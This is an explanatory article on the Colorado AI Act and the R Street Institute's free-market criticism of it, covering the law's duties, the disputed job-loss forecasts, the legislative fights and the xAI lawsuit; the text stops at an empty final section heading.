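# The R Street Institute's criticism of the Colorado AI Act

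## What did the Colorado AI Act require, and who are its critics at R Street?

The Colorado AI Act was a state law against discrimination by AI systems in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed it as Senate Bill 24-205 on 17 May 2024, when no other US state had as broad a law of this kind. The same month, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, attacked it as a costly compliance scheme that other states would copy. Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at R Street, later cited Colorado to Congress as a reason to override state AI laws. Consumer advocates, by contrast, complained that the Act was too weak. The Act never took effect, so the debate has always been about its text and what it would have done. Legislators postponed it in 2025, and Polis signed a narrower replacement on 14 May 2026, as CBS News reported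 in *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*.

### What the law covered

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* centered on "algorithmic discrimination", which it defined as any condition in which the use of an AI system "results in an unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavors people because of a protected trait. The traits included race, sex, age, religion, disability, genetic information, reproductive health, veteran status and limited proficiency in English. A system that marks applicants down for being over 50 treats them differently, but one that never sees anyone's age may screen out the same people by rewarding a recent graduation date. Lawyers call liability for the second kind of harm disparate impact, which means a practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects, without proof that anyone intended them.

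The word "unlawful" seems to limit the definition to unequal effects that state or federal law already forbids, rather than every statistical gap between groups. The National Association of Attorneys General omitted the word in an explainer on the Act and described the definition as covering any differential treatment or impact. No court had the chance to decide which reading was correct. The definition also excluded a company's testing of its own system for bias and the use of AI to widen an applicant pool to increase diversity.

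Most of the duties applied only to "high-risk" systems, meaning those that made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in making one. A consequential decision was one with a material legal or similarly significant effect on a Colorado resident's access to, or terms for, education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. An AI output was a "substantial factor" if it assisted in the decision and could alter the outcome, so a system could be high-risk even if a human made the final choice. The act excluded systems for narrow procedural tasks. It also excluded spreadsheets, spell-checkers and other listed everyday software, unless somebody used them as a substantial factor in a consequential decision. Insurers subject to Colorado's existing insurance rules counted as compliant, as did banks whose regulators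 imposed equivalent requirements.

The Act applied to developers, who build or substantially modify AI systems, and deployers, who use high-risk ones. Both had to use "reasonable care" to protect Colorado residents from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, though developers were responsible only for the uses they intended and contracted for. According to the National Association of Attorneys General, no state had imposed such a duty before.

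It is hard to know in advance what counts as reasonable care. The Act presumed that a company had used reasonable care if it met specific duties of documentation, assessment and notice, and the attorney general would have had to rebut that presumption. But each duty was also binding in its own right, so a company could still have broken the law by skipping an assessment, even if its software had never harmed anyone.

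Only the state attorney general could enforce the Act. A violation counted as an unfair trade practice, with penalties that the National Association of Attorneys General put at up to $20,000 per violation. A company had a defense if it could prove that it had found and cured the violation itself, through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and that it otherwise followed a recognized risk management framework. Individuals could not sue under the Act but kept any claims they had under other laws. The presumption of reasonable care did not apply to those claims.

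### One employer and its hiring software

Suppose a Denver employer with 60 staff buys software that scores job applicants and passes the best ones to a manager. The software is high-risk because its score is a recommendation that the manager relies on to make an employment decision. The vendor is its developer and the employer is its deployer, and the General Assembly's text would have imposed duties on both.

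The vendor had to give the employer a file describing the software's purpose, its foreseeable uses and known misuses, the types of data used to train it, and its limitations, including any foreseeable risk of discrimination. The file also had to explain how the vendor had tested for that risk, what it had done to reduce it, and how a person should use and monitor the scores. It had to contain enough for the employer to carry out its own assessment, although the vendor could withhold trade secrets. The vendor also had to summarize on its website the high-risk systems it sold and how it managed their risks. If the vendor found through testing that the software had caused discrimination in use, or probably had, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general and every customer it knew of. The same deadline applied if it received a credible report of discrimination from a customer.

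The employer first had to set up a risk management program, setting out the principles, processes and staff it would use to find and reduce discrimination. The benchmark for the program was the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, or an equivalent standard. The Act took account of the employer's size and complexity, so a 60-person firm did not need as extensive a program as a bank.

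The employer also had to complete an impact assessment, a written review of the software's purpose, inputs, outputs, performance, discrimination risks and monitoring. It had to repeat the assessment at least once a year, and within 90 days of any deliberate change to the software that created a new foreseeable risk of discrimination. It had to keep the records for three years after it stopped using the software. The employer could hire someone else to do the assessment, cover several comparable systems in one document, or reuse a similar assessment done for another law. It also had to check every year that the software was not discriminating, and post a public statement about the systems it used and the information it collected.

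The act would have required employers to tell job applicants, before making a decision, that AI would play a part in it, what the software did and whom to contact. Employers would also have had to give rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, including how and how much the software contributed, what type of data it processed and where the data came from. Rejected applicants would have been able to correct wrong personal data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible.

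That right of appeal did not depend on any sign of discrimination. The Colorado Technology Association, a trade group, complained in a letter quoted by The Colorado Sun (2024) that people could appeal a decision "simply because it was adverse", and the act's text supports that claim. A vacancy with 300 applicants could have produced 299 people entitled to appeal.

If the employer discovered that the software had caused algorithmic discrimination, it would have had to tell the attorney general within 90 days. The attorney general could also have demanded the risk policy, assessments and records at any time, and the employer would have had 90 days to produce them.

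Now shrink the employer to 40 staff. The small-deployer exemption lifted the risk management program, the impact assessment with its yearly check, and the website statement. It did so only if all of the following held when the employer began using the software and for as long as it went on using it:

- The employer had fewer than 50 full-time-equivalent employees.
- It did not use its own data to train the system.
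- It used the system for the purposes that the vendor had disclosed to it.
- The system went on learning from data that came from sources other than the employer.
- The employer made available to consumers any impact assessment that the vendor had completed and passed on, if its contents were substantially similar to those of the assessment the employer would otherwise have owed.

The condition about continued learning is awkwardly drafted. Software that had stopped learning altogether would fail a literal reading of it, which was almost certainly not the aim. The general intention is clear enough, though. A small firm was meant to be able to rely on the vendor's work if it used the product as sold, but not if it tuned the product on its own past hires or grew to 50 employees.

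Even with the exemption, the 40-person employer still had to use reasonable care, provide the notice and the explanation, allow the correction and the appeal, and make the report to the attorney general. The exemption covered only deployers, so a five-person start-up that wrote hiring software had the same duties as a large vendor. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group that supported the bill, nonetheless told The Colorado Sun that the small business exemption was "way too broad".

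### The governor's signing statement

Polis signed the bill with visible reluctance. Its main sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, had drafted it in parallel with an identical bill in Connecticut, which failed when that state's governor threatened a veto. The Sum & Substance, in *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*, reported that the Polis administration had asked Rodriguez to settle for a task force instead, while the attorney general's office worried that the bill had too few guardrails. Rodriguez went ahead with the bill, and it passed the Senate 28 to 7 and the House 41 to 22. Polis issued a letter when he signed it, and R Street has relied on that letter in its criticism since.

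He objected most sharply to liability without intent. He wrote that laws against discrimination generally target intentional conduct, but this one worked by "regulating the results of AI system use, regardless of intent" (Colorado Newsline, *Colorado becomes first state with sweeping artificial intelligence regulations*). He asked legislators to reexamine the idea before the law took effect.

This is a shaky description of American law, at least for employment. In a reply described by the National Association of Attorneys General, the Center for Democracy & Technology called the impact standard a "central tenet of our civil rights laws". The center pointed out that the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had already taken the view that both employers and developers should be responsible for the disparate impact of AI hiring decisions. If that is right, the Denver employer faced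 liability for unintended effects before Colorado passed the Act. The Act mainly added a duty to look for such effects in advance, write down the findings and tell applicants.

Governor Polis objected to regulating outcomes regardless of intent, and the R Street Institute's *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates* called his point "astute". The same commentary then argued that regulators should focus on "actual algorithmic outputs and outcomes" and leave the underlying models alone, which is hard to reconcile with that praise. R Street's other argument, that existing discrimination laws, agencies and courts should have the first try at any problem, was stronger.

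Polis also warned that the law would "create a complex compliance regime for all developers and deployers ...", a line quoted by R Street and later by Thierer. Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill* quotes the fuller sentence, which covers only those doing business in Colorado and mentions narrow exceptions. Even with those limits, "all" is an overstatement. The Act included a rule that people should know when they are dealing with an AI system, but its other duties concerned high-risk systems, so a factory that used AI to predict machine failures would have had no duties under it. Polis called the guardrails, the long timeline and the limits in the final bill "adequate for me to sign this legislation today". R Street reprinted those words but remarked that the letter read more like a veto notice.

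Polis ended the letter with a request to Congress. He feared a "patchwork" of differing state rules and wanted federal preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. He wrote that protecting consumers from discrimination was important work but "better considered and applied by the federal government", in words quoted by the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank. That reads as a request for a federal rule on the subject, not just the removal of state ones. If no federal law came, The Sum & Substance reported, he wanted legislators to amend the Act to fit evidence-based recommendations. R Street quoted the plea to Congress in its commentary but left out this fallback.

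### R Street and Adam Thierer

Former employees of the Heartland Institute, another think tank, founded R Street in 2012. The R Street Institute's *About R Street* gives its mission as support for "free markets and limited, effective government", and the institute describes its leanings as center-right. It takes no government money. ProPublica's *R Street Institute*, which compiles the institute's tax filings, shows revenue of $15.1 million in 2024, 99.2% of it from contributions. Its donors include large foundations such as the Hewlett Foundation, whose *R Street Institute* (2024) records a two-year grant of $1.25 million for general operations. Google, which has a direct interest in AI regulation, is also a donor. Its *Trade Associations and Membership Organizations* lists R Street among the groups that receive the most substantial contributions from its US policy team, but gives no amounts.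 The same list includes the Center for Democracy & Technology, which defended the Colorado law, so Google funds both critics and defenders of the Act.

Thierer works on technology and innovation at R Street, and previously spent long periods at the Mercatus Center and other free-market institutions. His objection to the Colorado law follows from a general view he held well before it. In *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right*, Thierer (2023) contrasted two defaults for policy: the precautionary principle, which in effect treats new technology as guilty until proven innocent, and "permissionless innovation", which leaves people free to build and sell new things unless harm appears. In a statement to a House subcommittee, *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, Thierer (2025) called these the European "regulate-first" and the American "try-first" philosophies. He said in the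 R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview* that the case for precaution is stronger when a harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic".

Biased hiring software plainly does not meet that test, and Thierer would deal with it through ex post rules, which impose liability after harm occurs under laws that apply to everyone. He told the subcommittee that Congress should block states from imposing ex ante duties, which apply before any harm, and gave algorithmic impact assessments as an example. The Colorado Act only partly fits his description of a regulate-first law. It required no license or state approval, so the Denver employer would have written its own assessment, kept it on file and started screening applicants. But it would have had to do that work whether or not anyone had been harmed, which is what Thierer objects to.

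## Why did R Street call the law burdensome, and does the evidence bear that out?

R Street made its case mainly in two articles: its May 2024 commentary and *Colorado’s AI law sparks regret*, which appeared in August 2025, shortly before legislators met in a special session to reconsider the Act. Thierer and Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, probably wrote the second article. They also published *Colorado's AI Law Is a Cautionary Tale for the Nation* in Reason magazine that month. Later in 2025, they wrote in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision* that Colorado would lose more than 30,000 jobs because of the Act.

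R Street's complaint about vagueness is supported by good evidence, but there is almost none for the job forecast. The evidence for the other arguments falls somewhere in between, and R Street misdescribes the Act in a few of them.

### Existing law

R Street thought existing law should come first. In his testimony to Congress, Thierer cited the Massachusetts attorney general's office, which said in 2024 that existing state laws apply to AI "just as they would in any other context". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Polis to veto the bill partly because nobody had first comprehensively analyzed the gaps in existing law.

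The Act's defenders mostly agree that the older laws apply, but they reply that people cannot use those laws if they don't know that software judged them. Consumer Reports' *Erroneous and Unfair AI Decision Systems* says secrecy makes consumer, civil rights and labor laws hard to enforce. The Center for Democracy & Technology and other signatories complained in a joint letter, published by the Consumer Federation of America, that companies often use these systems without people's knowledge.

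In the earlier example of the Denver employer, a 52-year-old applicant whom the software marks down for an old graduation date gets the same email as every other rejected applicant. To bring a claim, she would have to learn that software had scored her and that it scored older people lower. The Act would have required the employer to tell her the first. The employer's impact assessment might have revealed the second, but the attorney general could demand that document and she could not. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, defended impact assessments on these grounds, arguing that companies should have to look for problems themselves instead of waiting for somebody to come forward.

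Consumer Reports lists several systems that went wrong. One résumé screener identified having played high school lacrosse and being named Jared as the two best predictors of job performance. Another hiring test gave high marks for English to people who had answered only in German. Independent researchers found that an algorithm that hospitals widely used to choose patients for extra care was biased against Black patients, because it predicted who would spend the most on care, not who would become sickest. No individual patient could have spotted this bias. But not all of these examples support the Act, because its duty of reasonable care covered only discrimination, and mistaking German for English is an error rather than discrimination. The signatories of the joint letter wanted legislators to close this gap by requiring companies to test whether their systems were valid.

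In August 2025 some legislators proposed replacing the Act with a bill that mainly confirmed that anti-discrimination and consumer law covered AI. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) objected that this bill "merely reiterates existing law". EPIC supported a different bill, which would have cut the Act down to the individual rights EPIC called most important: to know about the system, to get an explanation and to correct wrong data. So even a committed defender of the Act prioritized notice over risk programs and yearly assessments. R Street's argument is weak against the notice requirement, because existing law works better when people know what happened to them. It is stronger against requiring a yearly assessment of every high-risk system, even those nobody has reason to suspect.

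How much existing law covers also depends on whether it reaches unintended effects, and R Street's position on this is unclear. It praised Polis's objection to liability without intent, but it also called for judging AI by outcomes. These positions are compatible if R Street saw bad outcomes only as evidence that somebody meant to discriminate. Perhaps it did, since it wanted officials to find "direct examples of systems being used to discriminate". On that view, the 52-year-old applicant has no case, because the software has no intentions, the vendor wanted to predict performance, and the employer wanted to save time. If R Street would still hold someone liable for her rejection, it agrees with the Act on liability without intent, the point Polis disliked most.

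Thierer's later statements don't settle the matter. He told Congress that existing federal civil rights standards should govern any advance rules on AI discrimination, and in employment those standards include disparate impact. He and Frazier then criticized Colorado's law because it "would expand disparate impact theories". That claim is doubtful because the Colorado General Assembly's definition of algorithmic discrimination includes the word "unlawful".

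Existing federal law had become less dependable. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to deprioritize enforcing disparate-impact liability. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, and workers can still sue employers themselves, but to do so they have to know that something went wrong, which is the difficulty Consumer Reports described. R Street's August 2025 article repeated that existing civil rights law dealt with many of the risks and did not mention the order.

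### Vague terms

R Street called the Act's mandates "open-ended" and its standards "ambiguous", and predicted a "bureaucratic fishing expedition". The best support for this comes from Colorado's government.

Colorado Legislative Council Staff, the legislature's nonpartisan analysts, concluded in their *Final Fiscal Note* (2024) that state agencies needed no new money to comply, partly because the staff read "artificial intelligence system" narrowly. The Judicial Department, which thought the Act covered any work that a computer completed without a human, estimated that it would need $673,957 and 7.6 full-time staff in the first year, mostly in its probation service.

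The disagreement continued after the Act passed. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 25B-1008* (2025) records that the department asked for seven staff to deal with one system, which gives people on probation a risk score, and that the legislature's budget committee funded half a post. Agencies also still differed over which of their systems and practices the Act covered, according to the same document. A 60-person employer had little chance of being sure what counted as AI if the courts' administrators and the legislature's analysts could not agree.

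Attorney General Phil Weiser, who would have had to enforce the Act, was also unhappy with it. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318* (2025), he recommended a year's delay if legislators could not fix it, so that his office would not have to implement "a problematic law". The law firm Reed Smith observed that businesses were struggling to work out how to comply, despite having had well over a year to prepare.

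Some of the breadth was deliberate. The groups behind the joint letter wanted to keep the broad definition of covered systems because a narrow one would be easier to evade. They also wanted the attorney general to keep the power to write clarifying rules, a power R Street's two articles did not discuss. Rules could eventually have settled many of these questions, but Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-189* (2026) reports that they were still unfinished in late April 2026, two months before the Act was due to take effect.

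### Small firms and open-source developers

R Street predicted that the Act would burden small AI providers most, "especially open-source innovators", and gave mandatory impact assessments as its example. This is a poor example because the Act required those assessments from deployers, not from companies that only wrote and sold software.

Critics also tended to overlook the exemption for small deployers. Nate Karren of the American Consumer Institute, a research group, wrote in Governing's *Why Colorado's Rethinking Its Burdensome AI Regulations* that the carve-outs "leave most small businesses exposed to the full extent of the regulation". That is wrong for any firm that qualified, since the exemption removed the heaviest paperwork requirements.

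R Street had a stronger case about small developers, who had no exemption. In his testimony, Thierer quoted the government reformer Jennifer Pahlka's remark that "paperwork favors the powerful". Documenting a hiring tool takes about the same work whether the vendor has five customers or 5,000, so the cost per customer is far higher for a start-up.

R Street's open-source claim did not distinguish between general-purpose models and tools built for high-risk uses. Someone who released a general-purpose language model for free would probably have had few duties under the law, because developers were responsible only for uses they intended and contracted for. But a free résumé screener would have counted as a high-risk system, so its developer would have had to write documentation without sales revenue to pay for it.

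### Duties before any harm

The August 2025 article described the Act as a "guilty-until-proven-innocent standard". This gets the burden of proof backwards, because the Act presumed that companies had used reasonable care if they did the required paperwork. EFF thought the presumption too generous and called it "an evidentiary thumb on the scale". It also feared that the presumption would make discrimination harder for victims to prove, although the presumption did not apply to their claims under other laws.

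Plenty of ordinary regulation requires businesses to spend money showing good conduct when nobody has alleged bad conduct. Restaurants, for example, may have to log refrigerator temperatures even if nobody has accused them of making customers ill. Whether such a rule is worthwhile depends on how common the harm is, how hard it is to detect afterwards and how much compliance costs. Calling the rule a presumption of guilt doesn't help to assess any of these factors.

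### Whether bias can be removed

R Street also doubted that laws like Colorado's were technically feasible. It argued that bias is inherent in systems trained on massive datasets to produce the most probable next word, and that attempts to train it away can skew the output in another direction.

This describes large language models. The Act also covered systems that score or rank people, such as the probation tool, and some of their faults are easier to fix. The hospital algorithm went wrong because its designers had it predict spending instead of sickness, and designers can choose a different target. In any case, the Act required only reasonable care, which a company can take even if it cannot eliminate bias.

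As evidence, R Street cited a statement in which the European Parliament admitted "shared uncertainty" about how to interpret the EU AI Act's provision on when companies may process sensitive personal data to avoid discrimination. That uncertainty is about the law, so it is weak evidence of what engineers can do. R Street could have made more of a related practical problem: an employer that never asks applicants about their race or disability will find it hard to check whether its software treats them fairly.

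### The forecast of 30,000 lost jobs

The number that Frazier and Thierer cited comes from the Common Sense Institute (2025), a business-oriented think tank, which published its study on 20 August 2025, a day before the special session was due to open. They called it "an independent analysis". The institute worked through several scenarios, and the main ones gave these losses for the year 2030:

| What the institute assumed | Jobs | State GDP |
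|---|---|---|
| Venture investment grows 17% less | 328 | $61 million |
| Venture investment grows 39.6% less | 764 | $143 million |
| The tech sector's contribution to growth falls by about 40% | 30,359 | $5.5 billion |
| Employers spend 10% more on technology for human resources | 1,480 | $171 million |
| Production costs rise 1% in six industries | about 40,000 | over $4 billion |

The institute first estimated how much new venture investment Colorado could expect in 2026. It multiplied the state's ratio of venture investment to output, $10,426 for every $1 million of GDP, by the roughly $28 billion it expected the economy to grow that year, and got $292 million. It then turned to a study of technology investment in Europe by the economists Jia, Jin and Wagman, who found that venture deals fell by at least 17% after the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018. A 17% cut to $292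 million is about $50 million. The institute entered shortfalls of this kind into REMI, a commercial model of regional economies, to get its estimate of 328 lost jobs.

The second scenario, which it called "more likely", used 39.6% instead of 17%, based on the fall in the average amount raised per deal in Europe. The result was 764 jobs.

The method in the first two scenarios is crude, but one can see how each step follows from the last. In the third, however, the institute noted that technology makes up 20% of Colorado's GDP and cut the whole sector's contribution to growth by about 40%. In effect, it assumed that a fall in the money raised per venture deal would reduce growth by the same percentage across the entire industry, including established companies that raise no venture capital and companies whose software plays no part in consequential decisions. It offered no evidence for this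 assumption, which made the projected job loss 40 times larger.

Combining the two European results would give a better estimate. If there were 17% fewer deals and each was 39.6% smaller, total investment would fall by about half. The institute's first two job-loss estimates rise in proportion to the cut in investment, so a cut of that size would mean roughly 960 fewer jobs. Even that may be too high, because the GDPR applies to almost any business that handles personal data, while the Colorado Act covered a limited set of decisions. It may also be too low, because a start-up can leave Colorado for Texas more easily than it can leave Europe.

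Frazier and Thierer wrote that the study "forecasts over 30,000 lost jobs". The institute wrote that losses "could reach as high as" 30,359, and in its detailed results it described them as slower employment growth, meaning jobs that are never created. The institute also made an error in its summary, which lists $8.9 billion of missing personal income. In the detailed results, that sum is lost business sales, and the missing income is $4.1 billion.

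The institute based its estimate of 40,000 lost jobs not on venture capital but on an assumption that the Act would raise production costs by 1% in finance, real estate, health care, education, insurance and legal services. It used REMI's economic model to estimate the resulting job losses. It called 1% "highly conservative" but didn't base it on a count of what compliance would involve, and said it chose the figure partly because so little data existed. Because the 1% applies to all production costs, a hospital's assumed compliance costs rise with its spending on nurses, drugs and heating. Finance and insurance account for nearly a third of the estimated job losses, yet the Act counted many banks and insurers as already compliant. The institute also treated a lawyer's AI-assisted advice as a likely consequential decision, although the Act was about people's access to legal services and the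 terms on which they got them.

The institute's most useful estimate, which got the least attention, was of what employers would spend on complying in hiring and promotion. It assumed that their spending on human resources technology would rise by 5% to 10%, or at most $99.4 million across the state. By the industry averages it quoted, a 10% rise is about $24 per employee per year, or about $1,400 for the 60-person Denver employer. That looks too low to cover a risk program, a yearly assessment and a system of appeals. Frazier and Thierer put the legal fees for a simple change to a start-up's privacy policy at upwards of $6,000. An estimate built from averages probably understates the cost to small firms, so R Street's argument may be stronger here than the institute's estimate suggests.

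None of the scenarios includes the value of reducing discrimination. The institute acknowledged that it had generally left out effects on consumers, so even if its figures were right, they could not show whether the Act was worth its cost.

### Other evidence on cost

The state's budget papers show little funding for the Act. A half-time position for the probation system cost about $67,000 a year, and by August 2025 no other agency had received money specifically for it. This is weak evidence that compliance was cheap, because the state's technology office had to catalog its software and assess the risks without dedicated funding, and the analysts assumed that agencies would ask for more later if they needed it. Software makers were also adding generative AI to everyday products, which gave agencies more to check.

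R Street also mentioned New York City's law requiring bias audits of hiring software, which the city delayed enforcing because of compliance concerns. This law is a closer comparison than the GDPR because it applies to American employers and the same kind of product. But the delay shows only that the city or its employers were not ready, not what an audit costs or whether anyone stopped using the software because of it.

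In 2026 critics began citing the Colorado Chamber Foundation, the research arm of the state's main business lobby. Axios' *Colorado is losing companies to rival states, report finds* (2026) reported that the foundation had counted 98 companies that left Colorado or passed it over since 2019, 27 of them in 2025. A separate analysis of securities filings found a net loss of 34 public company headquarters since 2022. Kyle Shannon, who runs a Denver group of AI enthusiasts, wrote in an opinion piece for The Colorado Sun that the foundation's report showed the AI law had helped set off a "tech-exodus". He also cited the $5.5 billion figure.

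The count starts five years before the Act passed, and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce (2026) itself blamed the state's "regulatory climate" in general. When The Colorado Sun looked into some of the 98 cases, it found other causes. Leprino Foods, a Denver cheesemaker, had closed an aging plant in California and moved the work to Texas. Meyer Burger, a solar manufacturer, dropped its plans for a factory in Colorado Springs after a major customer went bankrupt. The state's economic development office responded that 160 companies had chosen Colorado since 2019 with the help of its main tax credit, and it projected that they would create nearly 43,000 jobs. Because those jobs are only promised, they don't offset the 13,607 that the foundation counted as lost.

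Many of the 230 business leaders who signed an open letter in April 2026 about Colorado's declining appeal had opposed the Act, but their spokesman, the investor Dan Caruso, also blamed housing restrictions and the tone of state politics. Polis signed the letter too, although he told The Wall Street Journal, in remarks reported by PYMNTS, that "far more" companies were moving in than leaving. Colorado lost 11,700 jobs in 2025, its first annual decline since 2010 outside the pandemic. Companies can react to a law before it takes effect, so the Act may have deterred some, but nobody has separated its influence from that of the other factors Caruso named.

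## What did R Street ask Colorado to do, and what did the state do?

R Street asked Colorado for less than its language suggested. In August 2025 Thierer signed a letter urging the state to postpone the Act until August 2027 and narrow it, and R Street appears never to have called for outright repeal. Legislators postponed the Act by five months, then replaced it in May 2026 with a law that dropped most of the duties R Street had criticized. R Street probably had little effect on the outcome, because the governor, the attorney general and Colorado's business lobby wanted much the same changes and had far more influence.

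### The task force and the failed rewrite

In June 2024, a month after the signing, Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez published an open letter promising to revise the Act. Rodriguez then chaired the Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force, whose members included Loren Furman of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce and Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports. The task force met six times and published its *Report and Recommendations* in February 2025.

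The report grouped proposed changes by how hard it would be to agree on them. It said members seemed to agree on "a handful of relatively minor" changes but named none. They accepted that concerns about the definition of a consequential decision and the timing of impact assessments were valid, but hadn't settled the details. They disagreed outright about the meaning of "substantial factor", the duty of care, the small business exemption and the right of appeal, and made no substantive recommendations on any of these.

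In its August 2025 article, the R Street Institute complained that the task force had "offered no concrete solutions". The letter Thierer signed that month urged legislators to draw on the task force's "practical recommendations". The article is much more accurate. The letter also claimed consensus on "streamlining assessments and aligning with existing rules", but the task force had recorded agreement only that the timing and triggers of assessments needed work. It recorded no consensus about existing rules.

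Rodriguez introduced a rewrite, SB 25-318, on 28 April 2025, nine days before the session ended. According to an automated summary on Colorado Capitol Watch's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protections* (2025), the bill would have limited "algorithmic discrimination" to violations of existing anti-discrimination law and eased the burden on small developers. Those changes would have answered two of R Street's complaints, but Colorado business groups, including the Colorado Technology Association and the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce, opposed the bill at the hearing on 5 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25-318* (2025). Nobody from R Street spoke. Rodriguez himself moved to kill the bill, and the committee agreed 5–2.

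Besides asking for a year's delay, Weiser suggested to the committee that the law could let companies disclose their use of AI in consequential decisions without having to carry out "costly" impact assessments. Developers would carry out any assessments instead, with an exemption for start-ups. He also warned that policing so many deployers would be a "massive enforcement challenge" for his office.

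The next day House Democrats tried to add a delay to an unrelated bill, the National Law Review reported. Representative Brianna Titone, a sponsor of the original Act, blocked it with a filibuster, according to Simon (2025), in *Colorado's AI Act*.

### Four bills and a letter

Polis called a special session for 21 August 2025, mainly to close a budget gap, and put the AI law on its agenda against Rodriguez's wishes. Legislators introduced four rival bills:

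- Senate Bill 4, sponsored by Rodriguez and Titone, would have replaced the Act with a lighter set of disclosure duties.
- Senate Bill 8 would have repealed the Act and affirmed that existing consumer protections apply whatever technology a business uses. A committee killed it 3 to 2 on the first day, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25B-008* (2025).
- House Bill 1009 would have limited the Act to employment and public safety and delayed it until 1 August 2027. It would also have exempted businesses with fewer than 250 employees or under $5 million in annual revenue, as the Colorado General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) records. A committee shelved it the same day, at its sponsor's request.
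- House Bill 1008, which industry favored, began as what Simon calls a near-total repeal with minimal disclosure. A committee cut it down to a delay until October 2026, and it died in the House.

The letter, TechFreedom's *Please Pause and Improve Colorado's AI Law (SB 24-205)* (2025), is dated that first day. Its 20 signatories include officers of two technology trade groups, NetChoice and the Computer and Communications Industry Association. Thierer signed under his R Street title, but R Street did not lead the effort. The Independence Institute, a free-market think tank in Denver, sent the letter, according to *Tech policy coalition urges pause, changes to Colorado AI law*, a story on Complete Colorado, the institute's news site.

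The signatories asked Colorado to pause the Act until August 2027 so that legislators could debate it and the attorney general could write rules. They also asked the state to "tune the scope, triggers, and safe harbors" (safe harbors shield companies from liability if they take specified steps). They wanted to keep the "core goal" of protecting people from unfair or discriminatory decisions, though they added that current law already did so in most cases.

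R Street's article that month was harsher. It attributed a "savior complex" to many state AI proposals and told lawmakers to begin with Thierer's "try-first" approach. The letter was milder partly because it was addressed to the people who had passed the law, but the two also differed in substance. The letter's signatories accepted that Colorado might have an AI law if it was clear and narrow. R Street's article asked Congress to set the framework and leave states a limited role, such as setting training requirements for professionals who use AI in sensitive work.

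Neither the article nor the letter calls for repeal, although a repeal bill was before the legislature. The letter came closest to House Bill 1009, which had the same August 2027 date, but the letter did not endorse any bill by number.

### How the deal collapsed

Senate Bill 4 got the fullest hearing. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25B-004* (2025) lists 45 people who spoke, 26 of them in favor. NetChoice and the Computer and Communications Industry Association sent speakers, but R Street did not.

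By Sunday 24 August, Democratic leaders were telling colleagues they had the outline of a deal. Rodriguez had dropped a requirement that companies give rejected people a list of the 20 personal characteristics that most influenced the decision. That night he proposed joint and several liability for developers and deployers, without the safe harbor in his original bill. This kind of liability lets an injured person collect the full damages from either company, even if that company is only partly to blame. Technology companies said no other state had such a rule for AI, and the deal fell apart on Monday.

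Rodriguez then replaced the bill's entire text with a delay of the law's effective date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law*, in The Sum & Substance, reported that the Senate passed the bill 32 to 2 and that Titone took her name off it in frustration. Polis signed it on 28 August. The delay was less than a third of the 18 months that Thierer and the other signatories had wanted.

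Oduro (2025), in *In Delaying Its AI Law, Colorado Shows Tech Lobby's Power*, considered the delay a triumph for business lobbying. Simon cited an Axios count of roughly 150 lobbyists working on Rodriguez's bill and thought the industry had achieved remarkably little, because every duty in the Act survived. He argued that the Act had proved very hard to undo, but the legislature undid it nine months later.

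### The working group and the xAI lawsuit

Polis convened a working group that autumn, with members from technology, business, labor and the law. In March 2026 he released the group's framework, which removed bias audits and detailed mitigation plans and focused on consumer notices.

On 9 April xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in federal court to block the Act. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026), xAI argued that the provisions on algorithmic discrimination would violate the First Amendment by compelling developers to change their models' outputs to match the state's preferred viewpoints. xAI also relied on due process, equal protection and the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that limits how far a state can burden trade with other states. The Commerce Clause argument resembles R Street's complaint that no state may impose its chosen safeguards on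 the whole country.

The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April, its first court action against a state AI law since President Trump's executive order of December 2025. The department argued that the Act forced companies to consider race and sex, and that the required disclosures were compelled speech.

Three days later a magistrate judge suspended enforcement. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) shows that the judge granted a joint motion and made no finding on whether the Act was constitutional. McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026), a law firm's briefing, makes the order sound like a defeat for Colorado by saying in its headline that a court "blocks" enforcement, although its text explains that the parties had agreed to the order. Weiser had already told the court that he did not intend to enforce the Act or any replacement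 until he had finished writing rules, according to Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026).

The order also covers any replacement law passed in the same session. Weiser may not investigate or penalize violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI has until 28 days after the final adoption of rules to make that request. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) gives xAI's deadline as 11 June, four weeks after the new law was signed. This appears to conflict with the order, which ties the deadline to rulemaking.

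### What SB 26-189 changed

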